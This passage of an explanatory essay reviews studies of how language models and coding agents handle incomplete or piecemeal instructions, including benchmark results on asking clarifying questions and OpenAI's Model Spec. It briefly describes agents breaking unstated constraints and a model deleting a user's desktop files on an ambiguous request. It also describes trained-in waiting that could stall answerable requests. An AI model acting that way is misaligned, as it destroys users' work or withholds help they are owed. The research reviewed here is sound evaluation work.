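|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Describing a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, revealing the instruction in pieces lowered scores by 39% relative to the complete instruction. The paper also gives the drop as 90% to 65%, but even the best model averages only 78 with complete instructions. When models received all the pieces at once, they kept about 95% of their original score, so splitting the instruction lost little information. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

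By the last turn, the model has all the information it needs, so the loss comes from what it did earlier, when the request was still incomplete. Laban and colleagues found that models proposed full solutions too soon, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on their own earlier answers. For example, a model that has been told only about the 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60 may answer "three hours". When the user later mentions the melting, the model has to abandon that answer to reach the correct one, five hours.

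In a further test on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when all the pieces were in a single prompt and 59.1 when they came one at a time. Restating them all in a final turn raised the score only to 76.6, although the model then had the same information as in the single prompt. The earlier turns evidently lowered its score by about 14 points, so someone whose conversation has gone wrong would do better to put all the details into a new one.

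### Loss of ability or loss of reliability?

Laban and colleagues split the drop into two parts. For each instruction, they took the 90th percentile of the ten scores as the model's aptitude and the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its unreliability:

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The researchers conclude that the models mostly keep their ability but become much less dependable.

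However, the way aptitude and unreliability are measured makes that conclusion more likely. Four of the six tasks are scored as right or wrong, and on those a model gets full aptitude for an instruction if it succeeds in just two or three of ten conversations. If its chance of success fell from 95% to 65% on every instruction, aptitude would stay near 100 and unreliability would rise from about 12 to about 90, so the whole loss would count as unreliability. The split still shows that the model can do most of these tasks when the conversation goes well. But a person usually has only one conversation, so the average score matters more to them.

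Randomness in choosing words also doesn't explain the variation. Setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the instructions were complete. When the instruction came in pieces, unreliability stayed at around 30, even with the simulated user's temperature also set to zero. A small difference in an early turn can apparently send the conversation in another direction.

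The test is harsher than most real conversations in one way, because users seldom reveal a single fact at a time. Laban and colleagues checked whether this matters by splitting 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, and both models they tested became unreliable with just two. The test is lenient in other ways, since real users may never supply the missing detail.

### Repeats and training

Later work confirms the effect but provides less evidence about the newest models. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of their single-prompt performance on four of the tasks, but both models were also in the original study. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) used GPT-5-mini, but mainly on instructions that the model had often failed, so its scores were bound to be low and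 don't measure the usual size of the gap.

Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught models to hold off answering while information was missing, then answer as they would have answered the complete instruction. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on instructions given in pieces from 44.7% (95% confidence interval 38.3 to 51.4) to 71.7% (65.4 to 77.8). Trends were similar for five models and on two kinds of task outside the training data.

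This is good evidence that the problem isn't built into language models. But a model that has learned to wait could also wait when it should guess. For the "Grammar:" request with one reading that is clearly most likely, waiting would waste the person's time.

### Coding agents with a chance to ask

Asking questions matters more when a model works alone for a long time. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents 500 real reports of software problems, either in full or as short GPT-4o summaries that left out details such as error messages. In a third condition, the agent got the summary but had to question a simulated user who had the full report.

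Asking questions helped every model. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages don't show how much of the loss the questions recovered, since agents solved some problems from the summary alone. The simulated user could also name the files that needed changing, which the original report didn't necessarily do. The figures also deserve some caution because the paper gives absolute success rates for Claude Sonnet 4 that are above 60% in one place and below 50% in another.

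Vijayvargiya and colleagues then made questions optional and mixed full reports with summaries. A good agent would ask about the summaries and leave the full reports alone. The table shows how often each model asked, first when the prompt merely allowed questions and then when it called them critical to success:

| Model | Allowed: summary | Allowed: full report | Urged: summary | Urged: full report |
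|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama asked questions equally often whether it was given a summary or a full report, so its questions don't show that it noticed missing information. Qwen3 Coder never asked any, although it was about as good at programming as Claude Sonnet 4, so being good at a task evidently doesn't make a model good at noticing what a request leaves out.

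A model that doesn't ask may still have noticed the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 often searched the code for what the summary left out, which can be less trouble than interrupting someone. The experiment counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so it would miss any that an agent asked later, after searching. When the models had to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about four per problem and Qwen3 Coder six, partly because Claude first looked up what it could.

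### Agents in late 2026

Newer agents still struggle with missing information, in ways that depend on what is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, on 48 tasks. They made the goal, context or constraints of each task either ambiguous or absent. One task originally asked the model to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asked for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal named the file without asking for anything. They also varied the harness, the software that manages a model's context and tools, and completed 20,160 runs in total.

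An unclear goal lowered the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context made agents use about 66,600 more tokens per run. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but reduced compliance with the intended constraints by 73.0 points.

Both large drops are partly due to how the agents were tested. Nobody answered their questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about the goal counted as not having finished. When a request left out a rule, the scoring still included it. A careful agent might avoid a file of passwords without being told, but it can't infer every rule.

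To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete task:

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)J + CF$$

Here $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, $C$ is 1 if the agent asked a question, and $F$ is the success rate with full information. By this estimate, answering the agents' questions would let them finish much of the unfinished work, but most constraint violations would remain. This makes sense, because an agent can keep working without a rule but not without a goal. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that asking any question gets the agent all the missing information. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model, so developers may be able to get them to ask more often without retraining the model.

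Even agents that ask questions can fail at the task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least 4,000 dollars. The agent questions a simulated client before it starts, then works without further help. Li and colleagues separately test how well it understands what the client wants, with about five questions per task.

GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on those questions, but its software passed all the tests in only 67% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and 63%. Across nine models, those with better understanding also tended to produce better software (a correlation of 0.89), though more capable models would probably do better on both anyway. The instructions told the agents to clarify critical details, so this measures how well they ask when told to, but not whether they would notice the need themselves.

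### What OpenAI wants its models to do

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, calls for models that use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. This is an aim rather than a measurement of what the models do, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

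In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. It advised models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask when appropriate. Comparing the expected time lost leads to the same conclusion. If a wrong deletion destroys ten hours of work and a question takes ten seconds, a model should ask unless it is more than 99.97% sure that the user wants the files deleted.

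OpenAI's new Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against following instructions only literally and against the opposite mistake of deciding privately what someone "really" wants. According to Mowshowitz, a model should cover several interpretations of an ambiguous question where it can, and seek clarification as needed. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Short requests are difficult when asking a question would be about as much trouble as the likely mistake. Whether the model asks then depends on its estimate of what people usually mean.
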